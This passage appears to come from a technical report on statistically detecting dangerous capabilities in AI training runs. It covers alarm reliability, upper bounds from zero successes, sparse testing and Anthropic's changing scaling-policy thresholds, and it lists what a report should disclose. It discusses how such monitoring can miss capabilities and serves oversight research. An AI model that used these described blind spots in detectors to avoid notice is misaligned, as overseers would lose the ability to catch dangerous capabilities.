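This calculation assumes the detector is designed for a jump to 35%, as before. The model then needs 613 right answers in ten tests of 200 questions to raise the log evidence from zero to 7.6, the logarithm of the threshold. A model with 32% accuracy averages 640 and reaches 613 about 90% of the time. The detector could easily miss a rise to 28%, or one that came just before the end of the run. The calculation also assumes independent answers, and it covers only what the model does with the prompts and tools the developer tried.

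Developers can also draw a null result from weak evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk from AI that automates AI research. Part of the report's evidence was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Anthropic could have made this weakness visible by stating the smallest effect the survey could have detected.

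### How often an alarm is right

The most tempting mistake is to read a 5% false-alarm probability as a 95% chance that the alarm is right. Suppose a capability emerges in 50 of 1,000 runs. A detector with 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of catching a real change, raises an alarm in 45 of those 50. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 950 runs, or 47.5 on average. The share of alarms that are right is

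$\dfrac{45}{45+47.5} \approx 49\%$.

The answer depends heavily on the prior, the probability of emergence before any results come in.

| Prior probability of emergence | Alarms that are right, 5% false-alarm probability | Alarms that are right, 1% false-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

In the section on thresholds, a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic of 2,000 gave a 95% probability of emergence. That calculation assumed a 1% chance of emergence at each checkpoint, or 63% over 100 checkpoints. If only one run in 20 would gain the capability, the same statistic gives a much lower probability of emergence.

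The prior may be little more than a guess, so the developer can report the result for several priors, as in the table, and let readers choose the row they find most plausible. More of the alarms are right if the 5% is a cautious upper bound, and far fewer are right if a flaw in the test lets a guessing model beat the baseline.

The prior also affects how to interpret a run without an alarm. With a 5% prior and 90% power, such a run still has about a 0.6% chance of having gained the capability. This low figure depends on the assumed 90% power, which developers can rarely measure for a dangerous skill.

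### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose a model fails to break into a test computer in all 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the formula for zero false alarms gives a 95% upper bound on its success rate of

$1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$.

A model with that success rate would succeed about once in 67 attempts, and an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success by attempt 47. This matters most when the attacker can easily make many attempts and can tell which one worked. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 attempts without a success.

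The 200 attempts may also provide less evidence than 200 independent attempts would. If they consist of ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the developer has only 20 independent observations. The upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model can do is then 14%.

Twenty failures at each of ten checkpoints make 200 failed attempts, but pooling them gives a 1.5% upper bound on the success rate only if that rate stayed the same throughout. We can't assume that when looking for a change. The 20 failures at the last checkpoint alone give a bound of 14%.

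### Tests as a lower bound

An AI system can also have a dangerous capability that no existing test covers. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put the severity of danger on a single scale, where $y_t$ is the system's true level at time $t$ and the estimate $\hat y$ is the highest level that any test has demonstrated. They assume that tests never give false positives, so $\hat y$ is a lower bound on the true level.

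How close the estimate comes depends on the test sensitivity $r(u)$, the rate at which tests detect danger around level $u$. The estimate stays at or below some level $y$ only if every test between $y$ and $y_t$ misses. In a narrow band of width $du$, the chance of a miss is $1 - r(u)\,du$, and multiplying these chances across all the bands gives

$P(\hat y \le y) = \exp\left(-\displaystyle\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$.

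In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the developer wants to know when a system crosses level 5. If the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, the chance of still having missed the crossing when the system reaches level 10 is $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%. Then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to build tests for severe dangers, and the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of a miss becomes

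$e^{-(0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4)} = e^{-0.9} \approx 0.41$.

(The paper gives the probability as 0.4. Its text doesn't state the rate of 0.5, but this value reproduces its results.) Testing in the first unit above the threshold provides most of the protection. When the system reaches level 6, the chance that testers have missed the crossing is 61%, and four more levels of sparse testing reduce it only to 41%. Bova and colleagues find that the chance of a miss exceeds 80% if the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range.

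Sensitivity also determines how far the estimate lags behind the true level. With a constant rate $r$, the average gap approaches $1/r$, which is two levels when $r = 0.5$. A developer who knew $r$ could use this gap as a safety margin.

In practice, developers don't know the sensitivity. Bova and colleagues tried to apply their model to published evaluations and concluded that the sensitivity is difficult to infer from them. Real dangers also don't lie on one scale, and real tests give false positives, so an actual $\hat y$ can be too high. The 0.4 therefore illustrates how much sparse testing can matter, but doesn't estimate the miss rate of any existing set of tests.

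If a developer adds a harder test halfway through a run, $\hat y$ can jump even though the AI system has not changed. The developer should run the new test on earlier checkpoints before reporting a change. The developer should also write "no test has demonstrated level 5" instead of "the model is below level 5".

### Different thresholds for different responses

A developer can use a low threshold to trigger more testing and a higher one to pause the run or notify others (see the section on thresholds).

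Suppose the low threshold is 20, and the developer resets the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic to zero after each trigger. By the same argument as for the bound $T/c$, an unchanged model causes at most $100/20 = 5$ triggers on average in 100 tests. In the invented run, the statistic reaches 21.1 at checkpoint 7, so the extra testing starts one checkpoint before the alarm at the higher threshold.

After a trigger, the developer tests the same saved checkpoint on 1,000 fresh questions and confirms the change if the model gets at least 300 right. A model that is guessing passes this retest about once in 5,000 tries, while a model with 35% accuracy almost always passes. Across five such retests, the chance of confirming a false change is about 0.1%. The retests add 5,000 questions on average to the 20,000 used in the routine tests.

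The retest reduces errors from chance, but the new questions can share a flaw with the old ones. A good second stage therefore uses a different kind of test, such as a practical task instead of multiple-choice questions.

Anthropic has used a staged threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the 2024 version turned an earlier threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint" (here a level of capability, not a saved copy of a model). Reaching it would trigger further evaluation while the company prepared stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 suggests that the company's threshold for automated research might also benefit from earlier, more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences.

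### Acting on an unconfirmed alarm

The main argument for acting before confirmation is that some harms can't be undone. If a model that can break into computers already has access to the developer's systems, a week of retesting leaves those systems exposed for that week. Waiting also gives people time to explain the alarm away. Bova and colleagues list this as a barrier to effective testing. They say that a team under deadline pressure may dismiss early warnings as false positives and put its effort into justifying the dismissal.

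However, about half of all alarms are false in the example with a 5% prior. Pausing a large run for every alarm would be expensive, and staff who had sat through several false alarms might respond slowly to a real one. Anthropic also argues against one developer pausing alone, because if others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace. This argument applies more to long pauses than to the few days needed for a retest.

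How disruptive a response is matters more than whether the alarm is confirmed. Within hours, a developer can save the checkpoint, restrict access to it and postpone its internal use, and can reverse all of these steps if the retest finds nothing. These steps make sense even when the alarm is probably false. A longer pause in training needs stronger evidence. To prevent endless rechecking, the developer can set a deadline in advance, after which any unexplained alarm counts as confirmed.

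Anthropic's commitments on pausing have become more conditional. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implied a temporary pause in training whenever the company's scaling outran its safety procedures. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It says it may also pause in other cases. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls this a plan of action and not a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

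### How Anthropic's testing rules changed

Anthropic's policy originally tied testing to effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. For example, tripling both the computation and the algorithms' efficiency increases effective compute ninefold.

| Version | Schedule | Margin below a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute |
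| 2.0 (October 2024) | Tests at every fourfold rise, or after six months of improvements made after pretraining | No fixed number; informal estimates of further progress |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Reports every three to six months, plus analyses of individual models in certain cases | No fixed number; a reasoned argument about risk |

In the first version, if a test showed that a model was at least sixfold below a danger threshold, the next test would come after a fourfold rise, when the model was still at least 1.5-fold below it. The model therefore could not cross the threshold between tests, provided the margin had been estimated correctly.

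In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale. That assumption fails if a capability emerges suddenly, and the contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list sudden changes with scale among the limitations of one of its risk assessments.

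Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. It concluded that a three-month schedule made teams test often rather than thoroughly. These goals conflict if every test has to be thorough, but less so if a small automatic test runs at every checkpoint and a thorough one follows only after a trigger.

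Testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute also produces very few tests within a single run. If effective compute grows in proportion to training steps and the last test is at the end of the run, the two before it are at 25% and about 6% of the way through. A developer could use these results to check for a capability at a few stages, but a change-point detector would have very few data points to work with.

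Version 3.4 sets a schedule for reports but doesn't specify how often to test during training. Anthropic must also analyze an individual model when it publicly deploys one significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Because the 30 days start at that determination, a slow detector also delays the deadline.

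The policy contains no limit on the probability of a false alarm, no required statistical power and no rule for repeated testing. Since 2024, Anthropic has favored an overall argument about risk over tests specified in advance, because fixed tests may miss new dangers. That concern is reasonable, but nobody can calculate an error rate for the decision when both the tests and the criteria can change after the results are known. Developers could keep a small set of fixed tests with known error rates and use the broader argument for everything else.

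### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to classify a result. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

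The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, found that benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the previous rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval includes 2, so the scores alone can't show whether progress has doubled. The interval reflects uncertainty about the size of the change, but not about its date. If the analysts chose October 2025 because the curve seemed to bend there, an ordinary confidence interval would also be too narrow.

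People who know the evidence well have disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report. METR considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. After METR's later investigation, its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in a comment that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Her comment appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

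On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the filing based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore a forecast, although "met" makes it sound like a detection. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A forecast in the form recommended above would include a range for each, along with the record of earlier forecasts made by the same method.

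Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that it has in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Avoiding this kind of detection delay is a good reason to let forecasts count, but outsiders can judge a decision based on a forecast only if they can see how well such forecasts have performed.

Anthropic also changed the definition while it was approaching the threshold. In April 2026, it clarified that doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it specified that the threshold is not met if the overall rate of progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic published both changes, so readers can check whether a new definition altered the result.

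Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that heavy redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued that revealing what drives the acceleration could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold training methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold a detector's threshold, the number of tests or the number of false alarms.

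### What a report should disclose

A reader needs the following information to judge any of these claims:

1. The criterion for having the capability, including the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and number of attempts that the developer allowed.
2. Every signal that the developer monitored, including those that raised no alarm and those that the developer dropped during the run.
3. Every threshold and the date when the developer set it. For each later change, the report should give the reason and the result under the old threshold.
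4. The planned and actual number of tests, the run-level bound on false alarms, and the assumptions behind it, such as independent answers or fresh questions.
5. Every alarm, including those that the developer dismissed, with the evidence for dismissing them.
6. For a dated change, the confidence set, the spacing of the checkpoints and any later retests.
7. For a forecast, the range, the number of test runs in which such ranges were right and wrong, and the false-alarm rate in runs where the capability never emerged.
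8. For a null result, the smallest change that the detector would probably have caught, how long it would have needed, and the raw number of attempts and successes.
9. The runs used for validation, counted separately by how closely they resemble the new run.
10. Known gaps in the tests, especially just above the level that would trigger a response.
11. The response that the developer had planned for each threshold, and what it actually did.
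12. The kind of information that the developer withheld, and whether an independent reviewer saw it.
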